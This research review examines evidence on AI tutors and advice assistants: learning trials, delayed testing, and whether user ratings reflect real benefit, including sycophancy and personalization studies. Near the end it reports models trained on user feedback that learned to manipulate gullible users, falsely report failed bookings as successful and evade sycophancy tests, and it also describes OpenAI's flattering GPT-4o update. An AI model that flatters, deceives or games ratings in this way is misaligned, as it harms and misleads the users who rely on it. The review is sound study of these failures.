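Measuring an AI tutor's effect while students still have the tutor can be too early, because they often do much better with its help. Bastani and colleagues ran their trial with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Some practised mathematics with unrestricted GPT-4, some with a version instructed to give hints instead of answers, and some with only their usual materials. All then took an exam without AI.

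| Version | Practice score, compared with no AI | Exam score, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted GPT-4 | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT-4 with safeguards | 127% higher | No significant difference |

The students did not notice the problem. Those who had used unrestricted GPT-4 did not think they had learned less or done worse in the exam. Those who had used the version with safeguards thought it had improved their exam results, although it had not. Practice scores and student opinions would both have favoured an AI tutor over none, but neither version improved exam results.

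*Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* examined proof-writing and found that AI help raised homework scores but not exam scores. The estimated effect on the exam was −2.47 points, with a 95% interval from −5.60 to 0.66, which fits a modest harm or no effect better than a benefit.

Even a tutor that works well can look better at once than it does later. Google's LearnLM team and Eedi (2025), in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, report a trial with 165 British students aged 13 to 15 on Eedi's mathematics website. Students who got a question wrong received a pre-written hint, a chat with a human tutor or a chat with LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching. A human tutor checked every message that LearnLM drafted, and sent about three quarters of them unchanged. The table gives the share of students who then succeeded at each step:

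| Test after the help | Hint | Human tutor | LearnLM with supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question again | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| At least one further attempt correct, on the same topic | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| First question on the next topic | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

Students did 26 points better with human tutors than with hints when they retried the same question, and 4.5 points better on the next topic. The two figures are not strictly comparable because the chance of guessing correctly differs, but most of the immediate advantage did not carry over to a new problem.

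LearnLM's lead of 5.5 points over human tutors on the next topic is encouraging but uncertain, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to 12.4. The trial also does not show how LearnLM would do unsupervised. Tutors' most common reason for editing its messages was to adjust the pace before a student became exasperated, often because LearnLM kept asking questions after the student had understood.

*StudentBench* also compared AI with human tutors for students preparing for the GRE, an admissions test for graduate study. The two groups had equivalent learning gains. But they took the post-test straight after tutoring, so this result, too, is weak evidence of what they remembered later.

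### Why longer trials disagree

Trials in ordinary classes, over weeks or years, have found results ranging from a clear benefit to an apparent harm. Li and colleagues ran one of the largest, and Oreopoulos and Low ran another. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a third, from Sierra Leone, and *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, 2026) reports a fourth, from the University of Maryland.

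| Trial | Students | What they received | Effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 7,200 at 19 universities, over full terms | AI tools designed by their own instructors | +0.32 |
| Google | 1,763 in secondary schools, for eight weeks | Mathematics lessons using Gemini | +0.26 |
| Oreopoulos and Low | Below-grade-level pupils in 18 Tennessee middle schools, over two years | Khan Academy practice with its AI tutor, Khanmigo | +0.06 to +0.08 a year |
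| Liu and colleagues | 2,379 undergraduates, for one term | Access to an AI assistant on the course website | −0.37 |

The first three are effects on tests, while the last is an effect on final grades, among sections of the same course.

How students used the AI seems to explain part of the result. In Sierra Leone, teachers set the lesson's objective, had pupils work in pairs with Gemini, and then led a discussion. Teachers had agreed to 12 hours of this, and 69% of pupils reached that total. Pupils also learned to ask better questions. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026) reports that the share of queries aimed at building a skill rose from 68% in the first week to 90% in the last.

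Students in Tennessee practised on Khan Academy in compulsory sessions, but could choose whether to use Khanmigo, its AI tutor. The median student messaged Khanmigo on only a third of practice days, and in 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Just 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. The gains resembled those from Khan Academy without AI, so most of them probably came from the practice. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Sal Khan, Khan Academy's founder, emphasizes the larger estimate of 0.14 standard deviations for a full year of active participation, but that figure still combines the effects of the tutor and the practice.

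Supervision may also help explain a striking positive result. In a physics course with 194 students, described by Harvard (2024), a custom AI tutor produced roughly twice the learning gain of an active-learning class. The Hechinger Report notes that the AI sessions were scheduled and supervised over Zoom. Students left to themselves may behave differently. In the courses that Kobler and colleagues studied, 59% of the term's use of optional AI tools came in a single exam week.

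Comparing heavy users with light users would not establish how much use matters. Middle-school pupils in Arizona who solved at least two problems a week with an AI tutor called Goblins scored 0.11 standard deviations higher than similar pupils who used it less or not at all. But the pupils who used it more may simply have been keener on mathematics, as Barshay (2026) points out in *Same researcher, opposite results*.

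The Maryland result is the hardest to explain by what the AI did, even though the AI gave direct answers by default, which would fit the harm that Bastani and colleagues found. In *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, Bartanen (2026) points out that only about 15% of the students with access ever used the assistant, and about 40% of those used it only once. If the harm fell only on users, they would have had to lose about 2.5 standard deviations each, which is not believable because it would drop an average student into the bottom 1% of the class.

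The assistant could have affected the whole class in some other way. Liu and colleagues found that recorded participation in online activities, including assignments and quizzes, fell by 0.90 standard deviations. But chance is also a serious possibility. Across all courses, the estimated fall in grades was 0.29 standard deviations and was not statistically significant. The researchers assigned instructors, not students, with only 15 instructors in each group, so a few strict markers or demanding courses could make a large difference. Final grades also depend on how each instructor marks, unlike scores on a common test.

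Li and colleagues compared changes in scores between classes that introduced AI immediately and classes that waited a term. They counted only assessments taken without AI, mostly supervised paper exams. They attribute their better result to letting instructors design the AI for their own classes. Most instructors required students to attempt a problem or explain their reasoning before seeing an answer. Some built simulations in which students questioned an AI playing a customer or manager.

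Letting instructors design the assistant is probably not enough by itself. The Maryland instructors could also choose its materials and switch it to a mode that guides students towards an answer, but only two of them had it in that mode at the end of term. Li and colleagues' instructors had technical support and seem to have put much more work into their tools. They may also have put more work into the rest of the course, and the trial cannot separate that from the effect of the AI. The 95% interval for the gain is also wide, from 0.06 to 0.59.

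Exam scores rose in this trial, but satisfaction in the universities' course evaluations did not detectably change (−0.11 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.31 to 0.10). A university that relied on those evaluations would have found no benefit. But in a survey about the tools themselves, 16 times as many students in the AI classes said the tools had improved their experience as said they had worsened it. Fewer than half of the students answered that survey, and those who liked the tools may have been more willing to respond. Still, students' opinions evidently depended on whether the question was about the AI or the whole course.

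A tutor's effect also depends on what students would otherwise have had. In Sierra Leone, which is short of qualified teachers, the comparison classes had ordinary lessons. In Tennessee, the comparison group had small-group teaching and other practice software. The difference between 0.26 and 0.08 therefore does not show that Gemini is the better tutor. Google's report equates its gain with 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress in low- and middle-income countries. This implies that a typical year of school there adds only about 0.15 to 0.2 standard deviations, which is why an eight-week gain can equal more than a year of progress.

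Averages can hide large differences between students, too. In Sierra Leone, the benefit was 0.195 standard deviations larger for each additional standard deviation of earlier skill. By that estimate, a pupil one standard deviation below average gained only about 0.06 standard deviations. A developer would need more than the average effect to know whether an assistant helps a particular person.

Most of these trials also don't show whether adapting to the student helped, because they compare an AI tutor with a person, other software or no tutor. One exception is a trial described by The Hechinger Report, in which all the students had the same AI tutor. Half worked through problems in a fixed order from easy to hard, while the tutor continuously adjusted the difficulty for the other half. The students with adjusted problems did better on the final exam. The tutor adapted to what students could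 do, not to a preferred "learning style".

### How seldom researchers test again later

*Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 88 studies of AI tutoring published up to August 2026 and ranked the strongest claim each could support. Most studies assessed the quality of the teaching, such as whether the tutor spotted a mistake or gave useful guidance. Only ten measured whether people learned, and only one of those met the review's standard for transfer or delayed retention.

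Many of the other studies were not meant to show learning because they dealt with components such as simulated students. But of the 34 studies that reported some result for a learner or a task, 24 did not measure human learning. A developer could therefore read dozens of favourable papers about AI tutors without finding out whether students remembered the material a month later.

Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, show why the delay before testing matters. They randomly gave more than 6,000 middle-school students practice software with or without AI help. During practice, students with AI were more likely to get the next attempt right after a mistake, though they worked more slowly and attempted fewer questions. The evidence of benefit was much weaker on a test a week later. The most encouraging gains were only marginally significant. They appeared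 when the software combined AI with a requirement to master each skill before moving on, and were concentrated on material the students had practised.

A week is still short compared with the gap between one course and the next. The professors in Carrell and West's study looked effective until their students took a more advanced course, and none of the AI trials here reports results that far out. The positive results so far are good evidence that AI can raise scores on the material it taught, but weaker evidence that it prepares students for later courses.

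### When a test is the wrong measure

Tests measure only part of learning. A mathematics exam can show whether a student can solve an equation, but not whether they have become curious about mathematics or will choose to study it again. Adak and colleagues note that the research is concentrated in subjects such as mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to mark. Its findings may not apply to learning to write an essay or lead a discussion.

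Tests also become less informative once developers train on them. A tutor rewarded when students get the next question right may learn to give away the answer. An evaluator can check for this by later testing students on new problems without the tutor. A tutor rewarded for exam scores may teach little beyond the exam. *StudentBench* guards against this by keeping its post-test hidden from the tutors.

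A more basic objection is that people often want a task done rather than a lesson. If a shop owner needs a spreadsheet formula by noon and gets one that works, the assistant has helped, even if the owner couldn't write the formula unaided a week later. Testing the owner without the assistant would penalize it for doing what the owner asked. The unaided test matters when someone will have to work without the assistant, or needs to understand enough to notice when it is wrong. A programmer who will always have an assistant could take a test with it on a new problem, since the quality of their joint work is what counts.

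The ICML paper suggests letting users choose whether the assistant should act as a concierge, a collaborator or a coach, and requiring it to explain itself when it pushes back. An evaluator could then judge the concierge by the finished task and the coach by what the user learned. This would work well for the shop owner but less well for a student with homework due in an hour, who has every reason to choose the concierge. People disagree about whose goals should count in that case. Kobler and colleagues found that when AI tools were part of a course, students often pasted in the assignment questions and asked for the solutions.

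## Whether people rate AI advice by how much it helps them

The four standards would hardly differ in practice if people gave their highest ratings to whatever helped them most. A developer could then collect ratings and skip the exams, knowledge tests and follow-up surveys. In education, ratings often did not match test scores. Personal advice is harder to study because no exam can test how someone should treat a sister or whether they should leave a job. But several recent experiments recorded both what people thought of an AI's advice and how it affected their plans or their lives.

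### Advice that takes the user's side

An adviser can please someone who has had an argument by agreeing that the other person was at fault. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) measured how often 11 AI models do this, using 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's users had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every post, but the models took the writer's side in 51% of them on average.

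The researchers then ran two experiments on how such agreement affects people. In the first, 804 people each read one of four disputes from the forum and imagined that they were the writer. They then read an AI's reply, which either endorsed the writer's behaviour or criticized it, as the forum had. In the second, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers had secretly instructed the model to treat the person's actions as either justified or unjustified.

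The table shows how much higher or lower people scored with the agreeing AI than with the critical one. The trust scale ran from 0 to 7 and the others from 1 to 7.

| Measure | Imagined dispute | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the AI's response | +0.64 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the AI's competence | +0.47 | +0.43 |
| Likelihood of using it again | +0.83 | +0.61 |
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.03 |
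| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −0.49 |

People preferred the AI that agreed with them, but talking to it made them less willing to apologize, make amends or change their behaviour. They did not seem to notice the bias, since they called the agreeing AI objective or fair about as often as others called the critical one objective or fair. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) later published the work in *Science*, with three experiments and 2,405 participants, and again found that a single conversation made people less willing to take responsibility.

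Whether this is harmful depends on who was at fault. In the first experiment, the forum's verdict provided a standard for judging fault, but the participants had no relationship at stake. In the second, the relationships were real, but nobody checked who was at fault, so some people who declined to apologize may have done nothing wrong. Both experiments measured intentions immediately afterwards, and people do not always do what they intend.

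The gap is also hard to interpret because the critical AI told people that they had behaved badly, which could have lowered its ratings and made them more willing to apologize. Some of the difference may therefore come from the criticism rather than the flattery. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, instead compared a sycophantic AI with a neutral one that offered several perspectives without taking sides. In an experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the sycophantic AI did not make them blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral one. The two sets of results are compatible, since blame and willingness to apologize are different things, but the newer results suggest that one flattering conversation may do less damage, compared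 with an impartial one, than the table implies.

### Three weeks of agreement

People who confide in an assistant usually do so more than once. In their main experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic AI, a neutral one, a challenging one that questioned their views, or no AI. Those with an AI discussed personal topics with it in 12 sessions over three weeks. The researchers chose topics in which the person had done or was considering something possibly unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, because agreement is most likely to do harm in such cases.

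People gave the sycophantic AI the best ratings throughout. They felt more understood by it than by the other two, found their conversations with it more helpful, felt better afterwards and were more inclined to act on its advice.

Three weeks of higher ratings for the sycophantic AI came with no measured benefit to its users. It had done no more for people's emotional well-being than the other two AIs. Compared with the neutral group, its users felt no better understood by the people around them and spent about as much time with other people. They were less satisfied with their social lives, at 5.51 out of 7 against 5.70. That difference is small, and the researchers had listed satisfaction in advance only as an exploratory measure, so the result needs replication.

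Asking people about specific kinds of support may be more informative than asking for a single "quality" rating, which combines warmth and information. In a separate experiment, 391 people rated different kinds of support after one conversation with either a sycophantic or a neutral AI. The sycophantic AI's ratings were 0.54 standard deviations higher for emotional support and 0.73 higher for validation. For practical advice and new perspectives, the difference was 0.07 and not statistically significant. People could apparently tell warmth from information when asked about each separately.

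Ibrahim and colleagues also let 500 people try all three AIs, without labels and in random order, and choose which one to continue talking to. The sycophantic AI was chosen by 54.6% of them, compared with about 33% expected by chance. Those who chose it were more likely than the others to say that their chosen AI understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. A developer who recorded only the choices would rank the sycophantic AI first and might assume that its advice was better.

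### What a rating of emotional support measures

Even when people want comfort more than advice, and their feelings seem the obvious thing to measure, their ratings of how they feel depend on more than the support they receive.

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which people recalled a recent emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or a human stranger. The researchers then assigned each person a partner at random, regardless of their answer, for a five-minute text conversation. The analysis covered 944 people.

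Among people who had wanted an AI, those who got one rated the conversation as more empathetic, enjoyable and satisfying than those who got a human. Among people who had wanted a human, those who got an AI rated the conversation as more satisfying, but not significantly more empathetic or enjoyable. Yet when a language model scored the AI's replies for empathy, the scores did not differ between people who had wanted an AI and people who had not.

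People who asked for a human and got one did not rate the conversation any higher than people who had wanted an AI and got a human. They should have if the ratings depended mainly on whether people got what they chose, which is the explanation Shi and colleagues emphasize. A simpler explanation is that some people already thought well of AI and rated it accordingly. On either explanation, the rating partly reflects an attitude the person brought to the conversation. Most users of a chatbot have chosen to use it, so their ratings may be a poor guide to how it would serve people who have not.

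Ratings and choices also change with exposure. After the five-minute conversations, 70.1% of those who had talked to an AI said they would choose an AI over a human stranger next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. In a 28-day study with OpenAI, 981 people had daily conversations with ChatGPT. Their preferences shifted from humans towards AI, but only when the conversations were about personal matters.

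Researchers at Google DeepMind tested AI relationship advice with 992 people over five days. How competent, useful and close the AI seemed depended more on repeated use than on whether it was personalized (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026, *Tailored to you*). A company that compares its long-time users with new ones could easily mistake familiarity for better advice.

Comfort still has value. Someone who is upset at midnight and feels calmer after ten minutes with an assistant got what they wanted, and nobody can report that better than they can. But their rating is doubtful evidence for a developer that they will feel less alone next month.

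### Following advice and being better off

People who act on an assistant's advice presumably think it is good. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, tested whether acting on it also makes them feel better (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025, *People readily follow personal advice from AI*). In the trial, 2,302 British adults talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a randomly chosen control group discussed hobbies.

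Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the AI's advice. The hobby group had also received some advice, and 59.5% of them said they had followed it. People were not much more cautious when more was at stake, as more than 60% reported following advice that the researchers' software classed as high-stakes.

The personal advice had no lasting advantage over advice about hobbies. The researchers combined ten questionnaires about mood, health and well-being into one score. People who had discussed a personal problem scored slightly lower than the hobby group immediately after the conversation, but the difference had gone by the follow-up. They were also no more likely to feel that the advice had helped. *AIに人生相談、約8割が言われた通り行動 でも幸福度上がらず 英研究機関が6000人調査* (山下, 2026), an article on the Japanese news site ITmedia, reports that the researchers have since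 enlarged the trial to 6,474 people and three AI models. Between 74.6% and 79.3% of people followed the personal advice, compared with 55.4% of the hobby group, but their well-being was again no better at the follow-up.

The trial does not show that AI advice is useless. Everyone talked to an AI, so both kinds of conversation may have helped equally. A single 20-minute chat is also a small intervention, and the benefits of good career advice could take years to appear.

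After a few weeks, the two groups gave similar answers when asked whether the advice had made them feel better, which agreed with their similar well-being scores. One group's rate of following the advice was 16 percentage points higher, but that group ended up no better off, so a developer who treated the rate as a sign of success would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

Individual answers are harder to interpret. People who said they had followed the advice rated it about one point higher out of five than people who had not, and their well-being had improved more. The same pattern appeared in the hobby group, so it may not show that the advice itself worked. Perhaps doing almost anything constructive helps, or perhaps people who were already motivated to change their lives were more likely both to follow advice and to feel better.

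People may also exaggerate how much they follow advice. Cheung (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, looked at decisions directly. Participants made a donation decision with real consequences after talking to an AI, talking to another person or receiving no advice. They judged the AI advisers to be more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human ones, but their donations did not differ between the three conditions. They also judged the AI advisers to be more sycophantic, so noticing flattery does not necessarily make people trust an adviser less, at least on average.

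The trial by Luettgau and colleagues does contain one result in favour of ratings, because the version of the AI that people rated higher also did them more good. Half of the people who discussed a problem had a personalized AI, which had access to their demographic details, questionnaire answers and information about the problem. They followed its advice slightly more often than the others did (77.7% against 73.6%), and those who followed it found it slightly more helpful. Their well-being at the follow-up was also slightly better, by 0.05 on the combined score (95% interval 0.01 to 0.08). But even the personalized advice did no more for well-being than a chat about hobbies.

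### What users leave out when they rate an assistant

Experiments use volunteers and assigned topics, so ratings may behave differently in ordinary use. *Who's in Charge?* analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs of "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation will lead someone to form a distorted picture of reality, make value judgements that are not really their own, or act against their values. In one example, the assistant writes a whole message to the user's partner, and the user appears to send it word for word. Users gave higher approval ratings to conversations with more disempowerment potential.

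Severe potential appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, although it was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. The researchers also measured only the potential for harm, not harm itself. They could see that someone had asked for a complete message, but not whether it ended or saved a relationship. A person who has always struggled to apologize may be right to be grateful for the words. The higher ratings could also reflect who has these conversations, since people who like to hand over decisions may be easier to please. The result fits the sycophancy experiments but would be weak evidence on its own.

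Users may approve of each answer without noticing how much they rely on the assistant overall, or considering whether they want to. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) used about 140,000 prompts from chat histories donated by 52 people to measure how often each person had treated the AI as an authority on subjective questions, such as whether to quit a job. People were often unaware that they did this, and expressed dissatisfaction when they saw the analysis. However, the sample is small, and a report that describes someone as dependent may invite disapproval.

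Other effects occur outside the conversation. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one. The longer break slightly reduced loneliness and increased the time people spent socializing. Two weeks after resuming AI use, people who had taken the longer break were still less lonely than the other group. Most of them had used AI mainly for productivity, and during the break some asked other people for help they would otherwise have got from a chatbot.

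Participants knew how long their break was, which may have influenced their answers. But if the effect is real, a rating would be very unlikely to capture it. Someone who gets a working spreadsheet formula from an assistant has good reason to give it five stars, and won't lower the rating because they missed a conversation with a colleague.

### Advice with answers that others can check

A confident answer to a factual question can make people feel better informed than they are. In *AI advice suppresses people’s willingness to say “I don’t know”*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) report five experiments in which 3,132 people faced difficult questions and could always decline to answer. The researchers deliberately chose questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. People with access to the AI almost stopped declining. They were right about a third as often as people without AI,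 yet nearly twice as confident. When the researchers paid for correct answers and penalized wrong ones, people relied on the AI less and did better, but they still declined far less often than people without AI.

These experiments show that people could not tell from their own confidence when the AI was wrong. A user who feels sure of an answer has no obvious reason to give it a lower rating. The experiments do not show how often AI misleads people, because the researchers made sure that it was wrong.

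An expert could catch such mistakes, but even a correct answer from the AI may not be enough to help the user. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people medical scenarios and asked them to identify the condition and decide what to do. Some had help from an AI model, and others used any source they liked. The models were good at identifying the conditions on their own, and their replies to participants usually included at least one relevant condition, but participants struggled to use the models effectively. An evaluator who read only the AI's replies could have overestimated how much they helped.

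The evidence on investing is more encouraging. Baldinger (2026), in *Generative AI and Retail Investment*, studied customers of an American wealth-management platform that introduced an AI assistant in November 2024. Customers adopted it at different times, so Baldinger could compare changes in adopters' portfolios with changes in other customers' portfolios over the same period. Adoption raised investment in index funds, relative to individual stocks, by 7.6 percentage points. It also reduced "return loss" by 0.43 percentage points on average. Return loss is the expected return that investors give up by diversifying too little for the risk they take. Among investors with the least diversified portfolios, it fell by 1.01 points.

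These people chose to use the assistant, and on average it seems to have helped them. The comparison could still mislead if some investors adopted the assistant because they had already decided to tidy up their portfolios. Return loss is calculated from expected returns, so it does not measure how much money anyone made. The result shows that an assistant people choose can help them, but not that the highest-rated assistant helps most.

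MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice* also reports that AI advice would generally improve people's finances. Researchers asked 1,000 adults to write their own requests for advice on spending and investing, then simulated what would happen if people followed the answers from age 22 to 89. In the simulation, people's saving and spending moved closer to what is optimal under standard economic models. But the AI adjusted spending poorly after a change in income, and advised retired people to draw on their savings too slowly. A 30-year-old would have no way of noticing the flaw in the retirement advice, and could rate the AI's advice highly for decades.

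In *When AI Gives Advice*, experts also ranked AI advice on personal problems above the most popular human replies on Reddit, including for effectiveness, though they were only predicting how effective the advice would be.

### Which ratings to trust

Ratings remain reliable for tone, wording and taste, where users can see whether they got what they needed. They are also reliable for comfort, as long as the developer treats them only as a measure of how the person felt at the time.

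For everyday practical advice, such as how to sleep better or organize a week, the developer should ask for a rating only after the person has tried the advice. In the British trial, people's later opinions were consistent with their well-being scores, and in the shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues, buyers rated the better chatbot higher once they knew what they had bought. A developer would still need a comparison group, because people who act on almost any advice tend to report that it helped.

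Users can reliably say whether they understood medical, legal or financial advice and whether it addressed their question, but they usually can't say whether it was correct. High ratings sometimes accompany real benefits, as they did for the AI decision aid for knee replacement that Jayakumar and colleagues tested. The researchers know this only because they measured decision quality and physical function as well as satisfaction.

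Ratings are least trustworthy when the advice is about a conflict with another person. The user has described only one side, often wants to hear that they were right, and may never learn how the other person would have responded to an apology. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment with real conflicts, agreeing with people instead of criticizing them raised the quality rating by about half a point out of seven. If a new version of an assistant gained half a point on relationship advice, its developer could not tell from the ratings whether the advice had improved or the assistant was just siding with users more often.

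## Whether adapting to users makes their ratings less reliable

A personalized assistant adapts to the same person who rates it, which can make the ratings unreliable even if they were reliable at first. The assistant may learn what pleases the user, whether or not it helps them. Using it may also change the user's standards, so that they rate the same answer higher than they would have before.

A rough formula keeps the two problems apart:

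rating = benefit + pleasing + shift in standards

Benefit is what the user would score the assistant for its help alone, by their original standards. Pleasing is the extra score they give for agreement and flattery. The shift in standards is how much more, or less, they would now give to the same answer. Real ratings don't divide this neatly, but suppose that someone rates an assistant out of 10 in the first month and again in the sixth:

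| | Month 1 | Month 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| Pleasing | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Shift in standards | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Rating | 6.5 | 7.5 |

The rating rises by a point even though the benefit falls by the same amount. The developer sees only the last row and concludes that personalization is working.

### How memory and profiles increase agreement

Jain, Park and colleagues at MIT and Penn State tested whether knowing a user makes models more sycophantic in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025). They had 38 students use a chatbot for two weeks, sending it 90 messages each on average. They then gave five models ten personal dilemmas adapted from the Reddit forum that Cheng and colleagues had used, again choosing posts where commenters had blamed the writer. They counted a reply as "agreement sycophancy" if it did not suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

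Each model answered under three conditions: with no information about the student, with the student's full conversation history, and with a short memory profile drawn from that history. The last two columns give the estimated change in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic replies with no information | Change with conversations | Change with profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
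| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

For three of the models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the conversations it came from. The profile came with an instruction to personalize the reply, and Jain and colleagues suggest that this instruction may matter more than the information in the profile. If so, developers may be able to fix part of the problem by rewording the instruction. The result for GPT 5.1 shows that a model can have a profile without becoming more agreeable.

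The researchers separately measured "perspective sycophancy", the excessive mirroring of a user's viewpoint, which can happen without open agreement. Students rated how closely explanations of political topics reflected their own views. Giving the model access to a student's conversations raised these ratings only when it correctly inferred the student's politics, by about 0.25 to 0.5 points on a four-point scale. This is harder to call a failure, since explaining a tax policy in terms a conservative cares about may help a conservative understand it. But someone who reads only the tailored explanation has no way to tell what it left out.

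*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models a list of memories about an invented user, followed by a neutral question whose answer should not depend on the user's beliefs. In 200 such cases, a judging model checked whether the reply deferred to something in memory. The median model deferred in 97.8% of cases, and the best, GPT-5.2, deferred in 59%.

The researchers searched for cases that models tend to get wrong and counted a case as failed if any one of three replies deferred to the user, so these rates don't measure how often models fail in everyday use. A model with a 72% chance of failing on each reply would fail 97.8% of cases under that rule. But failures dropped substantially when the researchers removed the memories, so the difficulty of the questions can't explain all of them.

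A stricter definition of sycophancy gives a smaller effect. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) labelled 3,298 test messages by whether the claim in each held up, and counted agreement as a fault only where the assistant should have corrected or qualified the claim. Across 14 models, placing a matching user profile directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points. A conversation with a different invented person also raised it, while long impersonal text slightly lowered it. Some of the increase therefore seems to come from the presence of personal material, even when it says nothing about the user.

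### How far a simple remedy helps

A profile can distort an answer in ways other than making the assistant agree with the user. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, tested 13 models for sycophancy, irrelevant personalization (such as bringing a user's health into the answer to a general factual question), and "preference narrowing". To measure narrowing, they listed the possible answers to each request for advice, marked the ones that would be useful to a particular user, and calculated what share of these the assistant mentioned.

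They then tried a remedy on five of the models. Before answering, the model had to reason about whether the profile and memories were really necessary for the question. The table averages their scores for those five models, with 100 as the best possible score:

| Measure | No personal information | Profile and memory | Profile and memory, with the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding irrelevant personalization | 100 | 53 | 91 |
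| Mentioning useful options | 81 | 35 | 43 |
| Resisting sycophancy | 81 | 12 | 40 |

The remedy undid about 80% of the damage from irrelevant personalization, 40% of the damage from sycophancy and less than 20% of the narrowing. It worked best on the problem that users are most likely to spot. A person can see that a reply about tax law has no reason to mention their divorce, but they can't tell that the assistant left out a career option.

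The sycophancy scores measure how far a reply drifts from the general answer towards the user's preferences, as judged by a language model. In another test, Wang and colleagues reversed the preference in the user's profile, and 94.8% of the replies moved to the opposite side. This is worrying because the researchers had chosen questions that, unlike a request for a restaurant recommendation, the assistant could answer without knowing anything about the user.

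None of these four studies tested whether users gave higher ratings to replies that a profile had made more agreeable. The advice experiments suggest they would, since participants preferred an AI that took their side. Together, the two kinds of evidence make it likely that a profile can raise ratings without helping users more. A direct test would follow the same users' ratings and results over months.

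### The ChatGPT update that users liked

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's account of the best-known failure in a real product. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

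The update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

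Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. But the automated tests, none of which specifically tracked sycophancy, looked good, and the small group of users who had tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI sided with the users and later called this the wrong decision. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It has since promised to block releases over behaviour problems even when users' ratings are good.

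This is a company's early explanation of its own mistake, and because the company made several changes at once, outsiders cannot tell how much the thumbs-up data contributed. The ratings also came from users in general, so the model was learning what pleases most people. If an assistant learned to please one person in the same way, the problem would probably be harder to detect, because nobody else would see its answers.

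Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) produced a version of that problem in simulation. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, they trained small models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about urges such as taking drugs. Most gave good ratings for sound advice, but 2% were gullible and gave good ratings when the chatbot encouraged them to act on their urges. The model learned to recognize the gullible users from what it knew about them, and encouraged only those users. Its scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not change.

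Filtering the training data also had limited success. When a booking tool had failed, a chatbot trained on ratings learned to say that the booking had gone through. When another model removed the harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot learned to talk users out of the trip instead.

Later work with real people supports a milder version of this concern. GPT-4o became more sycophantic after an update in which its developer added users' ratings to training, and Kirk and colleagues found more sycophancy in models trained on people's preferences. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three collections of human judgements and found only a weak general preference for agreement. People preferred the more agreeable of two replies more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in one collection, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third. The difference was often largest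 where agreement was appropriate.

The exceptions matter for personalization. When the person had made an unjustified claim about morality or a relationship, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers to their own questions, and −2.3 points in Community Alignment, where paid annotators from five countries judge the answers. The two collections differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. Still, it fits Williams and colleagues' argument that users are easier to exploit than outside annotators, because the model usually knows nothing about the annotator.

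### When use changes the user's standards

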